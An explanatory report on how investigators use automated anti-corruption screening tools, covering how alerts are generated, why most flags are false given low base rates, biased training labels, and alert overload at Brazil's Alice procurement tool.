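# Information overload and skills gaps among investigators who use automated anti-corruption analytics

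## How automated tools flag possible corruption, and who reads the flags

Anti-corruption analytics is software that screens records such as tenders, payments or asset declarations for red flags. A red flag is a feature of a case, such as a single bidder for a tender, that often goes along with corruption but does not prove it. State auditors, anti-corruption agencies and financial intelligence units use the software. Financial intelligence units are national bodies that receive suspicious transaction reports and pass selected ones to investigators. A bank or other firm must file such a report when it suspects that money has a criminal origin. When a case raises one or more red flags, or gets a high risk score, the software sends a member of staff a message called an alert.

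Such software is appealing mostly because it can screen every transaction when there are too many for an audit office to read. Pakistan's national e-procurement platform, EPADS, processed 526,271 transactions worth Rs 1,408.58 billion in the 2024–25 fiscal year, according to Pakistan Today's *EPADS* (2026). A person still has to open whatever the software flags and work out what it means.

Some of the most detailed accounts of this work come from competition enforcement. Bid rigging, in which supposed competitors agree in advance who will win, is a competition offence and doesn't require a corrupt official, but both bid rigging and corruption often occur in public contracting. The OECD found that more than half of foreign bribery cases involved the award of a public contract, and it notes that corruption makes bid rigging easier.

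### One tender, from record to sanction

In an invented example, a provincial works department in Pakistan wants a road rebuilt and estimates the cost at PKR 80 million. Three firms bid 88.0 million, 92.4 million and 96.8 million, and the lowest bid wins. The system around this fictional tender is mostly real, and much of it comes from an account that the Competition Commission of Pakistan wrote for the OECD's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for detecting anti-competitive activities* (2025).

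Software can flag the tender only after somebody records it. The department and the bidders file their documents on EPADS, and the Competition Commission of Pakistan has announced an arrangement under which the procurement regulator shares the platform's data with it. Many older tenders survive only as scanned reports, which the commission's analysts download with a program they wrote that logs broken links and skips them. The commission reports more than 35,000 downloaded evaluations, against an archive of 53,457 tenders. Character recognition then turns the scans into text, but on a poor scan it can turn a 5 into an S or mix up the rows of a table. A tender lost at this stage never produces an alert, so the people who review alerts have no reason to notice that it is missing.

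Next the software matches records to identify when a bidder in one database is the same company as an entry in another. Suppose the lowest and highest bidders share a director. This would appear in the company register but not in the tender file. EPADS has links to the tax authority, the national identity database and the corporate regulator, which Pakistan Today presents as a check on suppliers' identity, tax status and beneficial ownership (the real people behind a company). The competition commission was still building its own live link to the company register in October 2026, its chairman told Arab News. Without that link, or if a company name is misspelt, the three bidders appear to be independent competitors.

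The losing bids are exactly 5 and 10 per cent above the winning bid, which is itself 10 per cent above the official estimate. The screening tool in the commission's OECD paper checks for bids that differ by a fixed percentage and for winning bids well above the estimate. It also checks for identical prices, firms that take turns winning, and winners who subcontract work to a firm they beat. It screens only tenders over PKR 50 million, so it would have run no checks if the department had split the road into two contracts of PKR 40 million each.

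In many systems the red flags add up to a score, and managers or developers choose a threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert. Set it too high and the road never comes up. Four quantities describe how well the screening works:

- The base rate is the share of all screened cases that are in fact corrupt.
- Sensitivity, which statisticians also call recall, is the share of corrupt cases that the software flags.
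- The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be well founded, and it is the figure that the person reading the alerts feels every day.

Competition agencies have only recently begun to publish precision, recall and false-positive rates. The reports from thirty agencies collected in *Computational Antitrust Worldwide* (Schrepel and Ribera Martinez, 2026) include such figures, which earlier editions almost never contained. Specialists also confuse the terms. *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption*, a brief from the Norwegian anti-corruption resource centre U4, uses "false negatives" for citizens whom a system wrongly accuses, but these are false positives. A false negative is a corrupt case that the software missed.

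An analyst now receives the alert about the road, along with all the others. Triage means deciding which alerts to examine first, later or not at all, and an agency may do it by formal ranking or by whatever someone happens to open. A sound alert can go unread at this stage. This happened with Brazil's procurement tool Alice, which sent more warning emails than the available auditors could open, according to U4's *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*.

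If the analyst does open the flag, she pulls the bid documents and checks the date of the estimate. Part of the pattern may have an innocent explanation, such as an estimate that predates a jump in the price of bitumen. Or the two losing bids may be cover bids, which were meant to lose. She can mistakenly close a rigged tender as clean or send honest firms into an investigation. At the Pakistani commission, such analysts work in a Market Intelligence Unit set up in October 2023. By November 2025, the unit had passed five to six leads from its tender screening to the commission's cartel department. Its account of the screening does not include the number of tenders flagged, so an outsider cannot tell how many flags it took to produce those leads.

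People with legal powers carry out formal investigations. The Competition Commission of Pakistan reported that when it suspected ten suppliers of steel structures of rigging tenders for distribution companies, it opened an enquiry under Section 37(1) of the Competition Act and issued show-cause notices, which require a firm to explain itself before any penalty. If an official took a bribe over the road, the case would fall to the National Accountability Bureau, the country's anti-corruption agency. The two bodies agreed in May 2025 to exchange information, according to the bureau's *Signing of Agreement between NAB and Competition Commission to Prevent Bid Rigging* (2025). A case can still fail when one body hands it to the other, because evidence strong enough to penalise the firms may be too weak to convict the official. The commission's chairman at the time, Kabir Ahmed Sidhu, pointed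 out that accountability laws demand a criminal standard of proof while the Competition Act requires a civil one, according to Pakistan Observer's *NAB joins hands with CCP to check bid rigging, collusive tendering*.

Even a finding against the firms may not lead to a sanction. In December 2024 the Competition Commission of Pakistan said that 567 of its cases, worth PKR 74 billion, were stuck in the courts.

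### A rule, a score or a summary

Engineers classify these tools by technique, but what an alert shows matters more to the person who opens it. It may show a named red flag, a number or a passage of text.

Fixed rules produce the named red flag. For the road, the screen would show something like "bids differ by an exact percentage", which the analyst can confirm with a calculator. Such rules became practical over the past two decades as governments moved tendering online and records accumulated. One project, DIGIWHIST, compiled 17 million tenders from across the European Union. South Korea's competition authority monitors public tenders with a Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. However, anyone who knows a rule can avoid triggering it. Our three firms could have done so by submitting bids that didn't differ by an exact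 percentage.

A trained model produces a score. Its developers give it labelled past cases, and it finds combinations of features associated with each label. The analyst might see 0.87 beside the road tender with no explanation, although some types of model can also show which features raised the score. Working anti-corruption projects began using such models in the late 2010s. In Ukraine in 2018, Transparency International had 20 experts mark about 3,500 tenders as risky or not, without seeing the amounts or the buyers' names, and used their answers to train a monitoring system called DOZORRO. The system therefore learned to predict what experts find suspicious, which overlaps with corruption but is not the same.

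Convictions are also flawed training data. MARA, a Brazilian project, scored civil servants on the basis of past convictions. U4 reports that critics objected because it learned only from people who had been caught, many of them in agencies with strong internal oversight. In this problem, known as selective labels, the training data record only the cases that someone chose to investigate, so undetected corruption counts as clean. Agencies continue to build such models. OECD's *Anti-corruption & public integrity* lists one that helps officers at Lithuania's Special Investigation Service decide which cases involving EU funds to examine first, and another, VigIA, that flags high-risk public contracts in Bogotá.

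Large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, produce a written summary. Anti-corruption bodies took an interest after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, though an OECD survey of 59 organisations in 39 countries, published in 2024, found few advanced projects. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts has since given its auditors ChatTCU, which retrieves case information and summarises findings. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *Fifth Computational Antitrust Report, launch conference in Paris* (2026) says that competition agencies have moved from using language models for office productivity to using them in case work. A summary of the road tender would be the easiest of the three outputs to read, and perhaps the hardest to check, because a false sentence looks the same as a true one. U4 cites a finding that even systems specialised in law made things up in as many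 as 30 per cent of cases. That figure is not recent and newer models may do better, but the analyst still has to check the summary against the documents.

Actual systems combine these techniques. In the Pakistani tool from 2025, language models extract names and prices from scanned reports, and fixed rules then flag possible corruption. The analyst sees a plain rule and may not realise that a model supplied the numbers. If the model attaches a price to the wrong bidder, the rule may flag two bids that nobody made.

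### Why an alert is not evidence of guilt

The Pakistani commission is preparing another system, the Bid-Rigging Detection System, which may or may not share code with the earlier tool. Design and initial testing are complete, and work continues on live connections to federal and provincial procurement authorities. In October 2026 the commission's chairman, Farid Ahmad Tarar, told Arab News that the system would generate leads, but that "every alert will be independently verified and assessed through due process". According to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan uses AI to Crack Down on Bid Rigging in Government Contracts*, the commission says that an alert will not prove that a cartel exists, and that supporting evidence and legal scrutiny will be required before any enforcement.

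A red flag describes a pattern that honest conduct can sometimes produce too. The neat percentages in the road tender make it reasonable to suspect coordination, but they do not show who agreed what with whom. Evidence of that would be a message in which the firms settle their prices, or a payment from the winner to a loser for no work. A score is even further from evidence, because it is based on how other cases turned out. Even if nine in ten tenders with the same score had proved to be rigged, this one could still be honest. The OECD therefore wants people to keep the final say over sensitive decisions, and wants any AI-generated evidence to have an audit trail showing how the agency obtained and assessed it.

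A person or company that the software does not flag may still be involved in corruption. *Rigged bids, real costs*, by the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority, cites research suggesting that authorities detect fewer than one fifth of cartels.

Tarar's promise concerns a system that is not yet running, and keeping that promise will take staff time. The commission estimated that reading its old archive at five minutes a tender would take 4,455 hours, or about 2.3 years of one person's work. Software removes most of that reading, but verifying an alert properly takes much longer than five minutes because it involves requesting documents and looking up companies.

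### Two problems, each making the other worse

One problem is overload, in which the software raises more alerts than people can examine. Staff leave some alerts unopened and respond differently to the rest because of alert fatigue, a decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them unfounded. ContÁgil, a Brazilian tax-authority tool that helped investigators in the Car Wash corruption case, reportedly did in an hour what took an inspector a week. U4 reports that its users still faced both too many alerts and false positives.

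The other problem is skill, because people who open an alert may be unable to judge what it means. Some will show automation bias, which means following an automated output, or assuming nothing is wrong when there is no alert, without adequate checking. Others will follow the software when it matches what they already believe and discount it when it does not, which researchers call selective adherence. In the OECD's survey, the organisations ranked a shortage of skills and experience as their top concern in adopting language models, ahead of data privacy and budgets. These organisations do the work themselves, but the survey recorded their concerns and did not measure how well anyone interprets alerts.

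Information overload and skills gaps can make each other worse. For example, an office might receive 60 alerts a week and have three analysts who can each spend 30 hours a week reviewing them. If competent analysts need one hour per alert, they review all 60 and have 30 of their 90 hours left for training or for finding out what happened in last year's cases. If the same analysts have never learned what a cover bid looks like, or what the score measures, and need two hours per alert, they review only 45. That leaves 15 alerts unread every week, or 780 a year, and no time for training that could help them work faster.

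These numbers are invented, and real offices may have more or less slack. Staff in a hurried office also stop recording why they closed an alert and whether that was the right decision, and analysts who never hear how their cases ended have little to learn from. If the agency later retrains its model on the cases that staff did pursue, the unread alerts will count as clean cases in the training data.

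## Why most flags are false, and how thresholds set the workload

Even well-trained analysts with time for every alert may find that most alerts are unfounded. If corrupt tenders are rare, a tool that seldom errs on a clean tender will still flag many clean ones because there are so many of them.

Suppose an office screens 10,000 tenders a year and 200 of them are corrupt, a base rate of 2 per cent. (These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured the share of unfounded alerts in Brazil.) Tool A has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, so it flags 160 of the 200 corrupt tenders and 980 of the 9,800 clean ones. Tool B has a lower sensitivity, 60 per cent, but also a lower false-positive rate, 2 per cent.

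| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt tenders flagged | 160 | 120 |
| Corrupt tenders missed | 40 | 80 |
| Clean tenders flagged | 980 | 196 |
| All flags | 1,140 | 316 |
| Precision | 14% | 38% |
| Corrupt tenders among 300 randomly chosen flags | about 42 | about 114 |

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same precision without any counting:

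precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For tool A, the probability that a flagged tender is corrupt is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or 14 per cent. The rule is easier to use with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a tender is corrupt are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 8 for tool A and 30 for tool B. The odds become 8 to 49 with tool A and 30 to 49 with tool B.

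Tool B does better because its false-positive rate is low. Even raising its sensitivity from 60 to 100 per cent would increase its precision only from 38 to about 51 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2 to 1 per cent would increase precision more, to 55 per cent.

Precision also depends on how common corruption is where an office uses the tool. If only 50 of the 10,000 tenders were corrupt, tool A's precision would fall to about 4 per cent and tool B's to 13 per cent. A precision figure from one country or one type of contract may therefore be badly wrong for another.

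### What a lower threshold costs

Tools A and B could be the same model with two different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from B's level to A's adds 824 flags, but only 40 of those are on corrupt tenders, so staff would review about 20 extra flags for each additional corrupt tender. If a flag takes one working day to review and a year has 220 working days, tool A's flags would occupy about five people full time and tool B's about one and a half.

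Now suppose the office has staff to review only 300 flags and picks them at random. It finds about 42 corrupt tenders with tool A and 114 with tool B. The office finds nearly three times as many with the less sensitive tool because its staff spend less time on clean tenders.

Tool A finds more corrupt tenders than Tool B once staff can review more than about 855 flags, because Tool B raises only 316 flags and can never yield more than 120 corrupt tenders. An office that could review all 1,140 of Tool A's flags would find 40 more corrupt tenders than it could with Tool B. This comparison assumes that analysts recognise corruption whenever they review a correct flag, and that they don't review the highest-scoring flags first. Ranking flags and matching the threshold to staff capacity are among the remedies for overload.

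Whoever sets the threshold also decides how many honest firms come under suspicion. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, point out that a false accusation of corruption carries a strong stigma and publicity can irreversibly harm a reputation. Missed cases are harmful too. They argue that if a government's tool fails to detect blatant corruption, the public may suspect those in power of tampering with the tool.

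### How rules add up

Most screening systems run many rules at once. The Dominican Republic's procurement agency monitors all procurement in real time with 21 red flags, according to the Open Contracting Partnership (2024). Each rule may seem to raise few false flags by itself, but the false flags from all the rules add up.

Suppose a hypothetical system has 37 rules, each of which misfires on 2 per cent of clean tenders. If the rules are independent, a misfire by one doesn't change the chance of a misfire by another. A clean tender then has a 98 per cent chance of passing each rule and a 0.98^37, or 47 per cent, chance of passing them all. The system flags the other 53 per cent, about 5,160 of the 9,800 clean tenders in the example. With 21 rules and the same invented misfire rate, it would flag 35 per cent.

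Extra rules catch more corruption. If each of the 37 rules independently catches 10 per cent of corrupt tenders, together they catch 98 per cent. But about 9 per cent of the tenders flagged by a single such rule are corrupt, compared with less than 4 per cent of those flagged by at least one of the 37.

Real rules aren't independent. After a flood, an honest buyer may skip the open tender, set a short deadline and get one bid, which would trigger three common red flags for the same innocent reason. If all 37 rules always misfired on the same tenders, the system would flag only 2 per cent of clean tenders. If the rules fell into ten independent groups, and the rules within each group always misfired together, it would flag 18 per cent. Other rules rarely misfire together. For example, a rule about direct awards and a rule about suspicious patterns in competing bids will hardly ever apply to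 the same contract. If no two rules ever misfired on the same tender, the system could flag 74 per cent of clean tenders.

The 37 rules produce an average of 0.74 false flags per clean tender, however strongly the rules are correlated. When the rules overlap, the false flags are concentrated on fewer tenders. An analyst may then see five red flags on an emergency purchase made after a flood and treat them as five separate pieces of evidence, even though the flood caused all five. A score that only counts red flags has the same weakness. One way to check for overlap is to model the flags jointly. Gnaldi and Del Sarto (2023), in *Validating corruption risk measures*, do this with fifteen Italian red flags, which they treat as signs of an underlying risk that has several dimensions and can't be observed directly.

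### Tests of red flags in Italy and Colombia

The arithmetic assumes that a tool's sensitivity and false-positive rate are known. Estimating them requires comparing red flags with known corruption, but so little corruption is known that researchers use substitutes such as police investigations or fines.

*Corruption red flags in public procurement* (Decarolis and Giorgiantonio, 2022) examined 12,786 roadwork contracts that local authorities in seven Italian regions awarded between 2009 and 2015. It counted a winning firm as risky if the police had ever investigated one of its owners or top managers for corruption-related crimes. Such firms won 15 per cent of the contracts, but firms involved in cases that ended in a conviction won only 2 per cent.

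The paper's linear models had a precision of about 23 per cent and a sensitivity of about 31 per cent when they used red flags that the Italian anti-corruption authority can compute from its own data. It is unclear whether the red flags did better than chance, because the paper's error counts imply that risky firms won about a quarter of the contracts, which doesn't match the 15 per cent figure.

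Only one of these red flags, a scoring rule that weighs quality as well as price, had a statistically detectable link to risky winners in the standard regression, and the link was weak. Such a rule gives officials more room to favour a bidder. Tenders that invoked "urgency", a classic red flag, went slightly less often to risky firms. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio suggest that corrupt officials avoid the red flags they know the authority is watching. That's plausible, but the estimate for urgency is also compatible with no effect.

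Decarolis and Giorgiantonio therefore looked for red flags that the authority does not track, partly by reading court judgments. In a case near Naples, firms had to visit the worksite before bidding. The official they met there passed their names to a Camorra clan, which could then dissuade them from bidding. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio coded features of this kind from the documents of 3,553 contracts, but the linear models' precision stayed near 25 per cent. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 100 per cent with the extra features. They acknowledge that random forests tend to fit their training data very well, so the figure is poor evidence of how the model would do on new tenders.

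For Colombia, Gallego, Rivero and Martínez (2021), in *Preventing rather than punishing*, tested their models on contracts that the models had not seen. They drew 225,000 contracts from a database of more than two million that began between 2011 and 2015, trained on three-quarters of the sample and kept the rest for testing. They predicted three outcomes:

- whether the comptroller's office had fined the supplier;
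- whether the supplier was on a chambers-of-commerce list of firms fined for breaching public contracts;
- whether the contract itself had received extra time or money.

The breach-of-contract model had the highest AUC, 0.912, which means that it scores a randomly chosen contract with a listed supplier above one with an unlisted supplier about 91 per cent of the time. But of the 100 contracts it ranked as riskiest, only 25 had listed suppliers, and in the top 1,000 the share was 10 per cent. The models for comptroller fines and contract extensions did better, with more than 60 correct in the top 100 and about 20 per cent in the top 1,000.

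A model can easily have both a high AUC and low precision. AUC compares one listed supplier's contract with one unlisted supplier's contract, as if there were equal numbers of each. In the Colombian database, more than 95 per cent of contracts had suppliers on neither list, so if even a small fraction of these contracts score high, they fill the top of the ranking.

"Accuracy", the share of all cases that a tool classifies correctly, can be even more misleading. In the example of 10,000 tenders, tool A correctly classifies 160 corrupt tenders and 8,820 clean ones, so its accuracy is 90 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for tool B. A tool that never raises an alert has a higher accuracy than either, at 98 per cent. Gallego and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that an agency look instead at how many predictions are correct among the number of contracts it can investigate.

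### Newer tests in Ecuador and Mexico

*A Cascaded Unsupervised–Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (Torres, Riofrío and colleagues, 2026) analyses comments that bidders post on Ecuadorean tenders before the award. It mentions earlier experiments in which language models such as GPT-4o-mini looked for accusatory phrases. Those models had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.97 but very low precision. Larger and newer models may do better.

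Torres and colleagues report much better results for their own, simpler classifier. Three annotators read 5,005 comments and labelled 143 as accusatory. The classifier had a precision of 84 per cent and a sensitivity of 91 per cent. Because only about 3 per cent of the comments were accusatory, that precision requires a false-positive rate of about 0.5 per cent. However, an accusation does not prove corruption. A comment that a specification fits only one supplier may come from a bidder who is being cheated or from a rival who wants to delay the tender, and the classifier should flag both.

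Other studies use a red flag as the outcome. *Unveiling Corrupt Practices in Public Procurement Across Europe* uses models to predict single bidding on otherwise competitive tenders from the text of the tender documents. These predictions could be useful as an early warning, but they can't show whether single bidding is a sign of corruption.

The least favourable result for red flags comes from Mexico. In *Learning from sanctioned government suppliers*, Medina-Hernández, Kertész and Fazekas (2025) studied 2.3 million federally funded contracts from 2011 to 2022. They labelled every contract of a supplier that the authorities had sanctioned for corrupt conduct in public contracting or identified as issuing invoices for fictitious business. The labelled contracts made up 2.2 to 5 per cent of the total, depending on the year. They then ranked the contracts by the Corruption Risk Index, which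 combines standard red flags such as single bidding, short deadlines and the lack of an open procedure.

They judged rankings by a measure called lift. If an auditor works down the list from the top, lift is the number of labelled contracts she finds divided by the number she would expect in a random list of the same length. Averaged over all possible lengths, the index had a lift of 0.63, so she would usually have done better with a random list. Their best machine-learning model had a lift of 2.3. It relied mostly on each supplier's position in the network of buyers and suppliers, though traditional red flags also helped. Even so, if 3 per cent of contracts carry a label, a lift of 2.3 means about 7 labelled contracts in every 100 reviewed.

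The index was handicapped by missing information on single bidding for more than 85 per cent of contracts. Medina-Hernández and colleagues also suspect that the sanctions used as labels are unreliable. About three-quarters of the contracts were direct awards, which the index treats as risky. But direct awards leave few documents to audit, and audits lead to sanctions more often after well-documented open tenders, so suppliers that rely almost entirely on direct awards may escape sanctions. Among suppliers that rely less on direct awards, predicted risk did rise with the share of direct awards, as expected if they are a red flag. So either the index or the sanctions may be a poor guide to corruption, and the Mexican data aren't enough to tell which.

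### Corruption that never enters the data

The Mexican problem is a case of selective labels, the flaw that critics saw in Brazil's MARA and that the Colombian models share. Gallego and colleagues say that their comptroller model predicts the malfeasance that auditors detected, not necessarily malfeasance itself. They also note a bias in the list of firms fined for breaching contracts, because the public buyers impose the fines and a corrupt official is unlikely to fine an accomplice. Köbis and colleagues point out that political agendas can also influence whom the authorities investigate and prosecute.

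One way to avoid this problem is to predict something that the procurement system records for every contract. Gallego and colleagues predicted contract extensions. The developers of VigIA, the Bogotá tool, also used only outcomes that the procurement process generates, according to *VigIA: prioritizing public procurement oversight with machine learning models and risk indices*. Investigators' choices don't affect such data, but delays and extra costs may have little to do with bribery. In the Italian study, neither was noticeably correlated with police investigations of the winning firm, although the figures were available for fewer than half the contracts.

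Another approach is to stop treating unlabelled cases as clean. Statisticians call this positive–unlabelled learning: some cases are known to be positive, and the rest are an unknown mixture. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) sets out the simplest version, which assumes that every positive case has the same chance, c, of receiving a label. The true probability that a case is positive is then the probability that it has a label, divided by c. For a whole set of tenders this becomes:

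true base rate = share of tenders with a label ÷ c

Nobody knows c for corruption, and it can't be worked out from the number of sanctions alone. Suppose the authorities have sanctioned the winners of 100 out of 10,000 tenders, and every sanction was deserved. If they catch half of all corruption, there are 200 corrupt tenders, as in the earlier example, and tool A's precision is 14 per cent. If they catch a fifth, there are 500 corrupt tenders and the precision is 30 per cent. If they catch a tenth, there are 1,000 and the precision is 47 per cent.

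The value of c is also unlikely to be the same for every case. Medina-Hernández and colleagues say that assuming a constant c is rarely valid, and that the assumption does not hold for their own data because a rigged open tender is easier to audit than a corrupt direct award. They also decline to choose between models by precision or sensitivity, because they have no confirmed clean contracts to compare against.

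Incomplete labels can make a tool look worse or better than it is. In the earlier example of an office with 200 corrupt tenders, suppose the authorities have caught a random half of them. Tool A's 1,140 flags would include about 80 of these 100 known cases. A researcher who counted only those 80 as correct would put the tool's precision at 7 per cent, half the true figure. If the authorities instead tend to catch the same obvious schemes that the tool looks for, all 100 known cases could be among its 160 correct flags. Its sensitivity would then appear to be 100 per cent, even though both the tool and the authorities had missed the other 40 corrupt tenders.

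To estimate how many cases a tool misses, an agency would have to investigate a random sample of tenders, including ones with no flags. If 2 per cent of tenders are corrupt, a sample of 500 would contain only about ten corrupt ones, and a thorough investigation could still miss some of them. Investigators would also have to agree on what counts as corruption. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) compares two earlier research projects that counted corruption irregularities in municipalities by hand. The two counts sometimes differed for the same municipality, and one of the coders had used a broader scale.

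## Alert volume and staff capacity in Brazil and the European Union

Brazilian auditors have published enough about one tool, Alice, to compare the number of alerts it raises with the number that staff record having checked. The comptroller general's office (CGU), the internal auditor of the federal executive, built Alice in 2014 to screen tenders before the government awards them. In 2016 it gave the tool to the federal audit court (TCU), which audits the government from outside and has since developed its own version. A third version, Alice Nacional, dates from 2019 and screens tenders that state and municipal audit courts send in. Figures for one version don't necessarily apply to the others.

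### Alice's daily cycle at the CGU

*ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes the current CGU version of Alice. The system starts in the morning by collecting new tenders and direct awards from the federal purchasing portal, the official gazette, and the purchasing sites of two state-controlled banks and the oil company Petrobras. Some states and municipalities also buy through these sites, so Alice screens their tenders too. Twice a day it runs 37 automated audit rules on the new material, which includes about 500 tenders.

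Some of the rules search tender documents for wording that may restrict competition, such as a demand for a certificate the law does not require. Others check suppliers and contract details against government records. Alice draws on 46 databases, including tax records and registers of firms banned from public contracts. Another rule compares prices with those of past purchases.

The system then sends emails to more than 900 people in 312 public bodies. At the end of 2024, fewer than half of the recipients worked for the CGU. The rest worked for bodies that the CGU audits, or for bodies outside its remit, such as courts. The emails list the purchases that Alice has analysed, with any alerts beside them, so recipients must skip over the purchases that raised no alert.

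For the most critical alerts, Alice sends an email, which nobody has to answer, and also opens a task in the CGU's case system. An auditor must then confirm or dismiss the alert within eight calendar days of the tender's publication (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, *Alice*, 2022).

The CGU has about 1,157 audit staff, who also do all its other audits. Its total workforce shrank from 2,884 in January 2012 to 2,060 in December 2020, while federal purchasing grew.

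### How many alerts staff check

In 2021 Alice screened 139,566 purchases. Bodies that the CGU oversees made 35,461 of them, which produced 4,528 alerts. The case system holds an analysis for 646 of those alerts, or 14 per cent.

Staff did not necessarily ignore the other 3,882. Rocha and colleagues note that auditors may have settled some problems by contacting the buyer, and that the buyer's own internal auditors may have dealt with others. Someone may also have read an alert and seen nothing wrong. None of this would leave a record in the case system, so 14 per cent is a minimum.

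The pattern was similar in 2020, when Alice sent 1,276 alerts and the CGU opened 77 preventive audits in response, or about one for every 17 alerts. A preventive audit is a detailed examination of a tender before the award, so this count would also exclude alerts that an auditor looked at and dismissed.

Alice raises some alerts only because a tender is large. Gottselig (2022), in *ALICE no país das auditorias*, built a dashboard of the tool's data and noticed many alerts on the most expensive tenders. Specialists in the tool's rules explained that Alice raises an alert for every tender worth more than R$10 million. Auditors have good reason to look at large contracts, but these alerts take up space in the same inbox as alerts about banned suppliers.

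The evidence about the TCU is thinner. In an interview in 2020 or early 2021, one developer said that auditors had complained of inboxes overloaded with Alice's messages, and that the court lacked the staff to check every alert. This account is second-hand and includes no count of emails sent or opened.

The developer was one of 13 people interviewed about Brazilian anti-corruption software between June 2020 and March 2021. Four built tools inside government, seven built them outside it, and two were experts. Brazil then had at least 31 such tools in operation. Public agencies had developed 23 of them and civil society groups seven, and IBM had supplied one. The interviewees had technical backgrounds, so they knew how the tools work but had less direct knowledge of what it is like to receive the alerts.

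Most developers judged their tools by accuracy, even though they knew that the people receiving the alerts might ignore them. ContÁgil, which Brazil's tax authority uses to search for tax fraud and money laundering, gave its users too many alerts. The authority's Sisam tool helps customs inspectors choose which shipments to check. The inspectors distrusted it at first but began to rely on it as they saw more of its predictions come true.

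Fernando Sola, who created FARO, a tool that assesses complaints from the public, said at an event in 2021 that he was disappointed with it. He had expected FARO to decide which complaints deserved a closer look, freeing many people for other work. It did well on some complaints, but a person still had to decide on others.

Tools outside government also depend on people to act on what they find. Rosie, a bot built by volunteers, checks the expense claims of members of Brazil's lower house of Congress. In three months it flagged more than 3,000 suspicious expenses, including alcohol, which the rules forbid, and a single meal that cost as much as 12 kilograms of food. Its creators then worked intensively to turn findings into formal requests for investigation. They reported 629 doubtful reimbursements claimed by 216 members, about a fifth as many as the bot had flagged. Some politicians apologised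 and promised to repay the money. Rosie also posts its findings on Twitter, where no one in particular is responsible for acting on them and they have drawn fewer likes and retweets than its creators hoped.

### Thirteen unfounded alerts out of 17

The best-known figure on the quality of Alice's alerts, 76.4 per cent unfounded, comes from *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*. In it, the CGU auditors Dantas and Martins judged 13 of 17 alerts from 2021 to be unfounded and four well founded. All 17 concerned Serpro, Dataprev or Telebras, which are state-owned technology and telecommunications companies.

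Dantas and Martins chose these companies because the data were easy to obtain and they had a deadline. Even if the 17 alerts had been a random sample, the true share of unfounded alerts could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. The list also includes a Serpro tender for maintaining backup power equipment twice, both times as a false positive. One of the four well-founded alerts, on a Dataprev purchase of computers, was still under review in March 2022. Counting the Serpro tender once and leaving out the Dataprev purchase gives 12 unfounded alerts out of 15, or 80 per cent.

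The share may differ for ordinary government departments. State-owned companies buy under their own law, and Dantas and Martins suggest that rules adapted to that law would produce fewer false positives.

A precision of about 24 per cent would fall between those of the invented tools A and B. But "well founded" here means the auditors confirmed a problem with the tender, such as an inflated price, an unjustified estimate or a restriction on competition. Officials can make such mistakes without taking bribes, so the share of alerts that pointed to corruption was probably lower.

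Auditors may also disagree about whether an alert is well founded. To check a price alert, they have to work out the market price. CGU's *Inovando na Prática* (2026) says the office has had no standard method for this, so two auditors can arrive at different market prices for the same tender. One could then confirm an alert that the other would dismiss.

Despite the false positives, Dantas and Martins concluded that Alice's benefits exceeded its costs. They counted R$18.4 million in financial benefits from three of the well-founded alerts, enough to pay one auditor for about 60 years at the R$25,000 monthly salary they used for comparison.

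They did not record the hours that staff spent on the alerts. They say only that one auditor usually handles each alert and takes up to seven working days. If every alert had taken the full seven days, the 17 alerts would have taken 119 working days, or a little over half of one person's working year. At the salary they give, that is about R$162,000, so the benefits were more than 100 times the cost of the auditors' time.

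About 90 per cent of the benefits came from one tender for a modular data centre. Without it, the benefits would still have been about 11 times the cost. The conclusion therefore holds under a pessimistic assumption about hours, at least for these three companies. However, the comparison leaves out the cost of building and running Alice, and what else the auditors could have achieved in that time. It also assumes that nobody would have corrected the tenders without the alerts.

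### Alerts that expire

A backlog of alerts normally follows a simple rule:

backlog at the end of the week = backlog at the start + new alerts − alerts reviewed

In 2021, the bodies that the CGU oversees generated about 87 alerts a week, and staff recorded about 12 reviews. If every alert without a recorded review had stayed in a queue, the queue would have grown by 75 a week and reached almost 3,900 by the end of the year. At 12 reviews a week, clearing it would have taken about six years.

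Alerts expire, so in practice the queue doesn't grow like this. Before the award, an auditor can persuade the buyer to correct the documents or cancel the tender. Once the buyer has signed a contract and paid too much, the government has to recover the money through administrative or court proceedings, which Rocha and colleagues describe as slow and expensive. An old alert can no longer prevent the loss, but it may still help an investigator build a case against the supplier.

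If each of the 4,528 alerts was useful for eight days, about 99 were live on an average day. Around 75 alerts expired every week without a recorded review, but a manager who saw 99 waiting might think the office was only slightly behind.

Eight calendar days contain at most six working days, so an alert that took the full seven working days Dantas and Martins mention would miss the deadline even if the auditor started on the day of publication.

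The order of review also matters. A hypothetical office receives 20 alerts a week, can review 12, and always opens the oldest first. After two weeks, 16 alerts are waiting and a new one will wait more than nine days. If alerts are useful for only eight days, the staff will soon open only expired ones. They will still complete 12 reviews a week and their activity reports will look the same, but they will no longer prevent anything. If they discarded expired alerts or started with the newest, nearly all of the 12 reviews could be in time.

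In 2021, Alice raised more alerts in November than in any other month. An auditor with a free week in March can't use it to review a tender that won't be published until November. An office with enough staff on average over the year can therefore still leave alerts unreviewed when many tenders are published close together.

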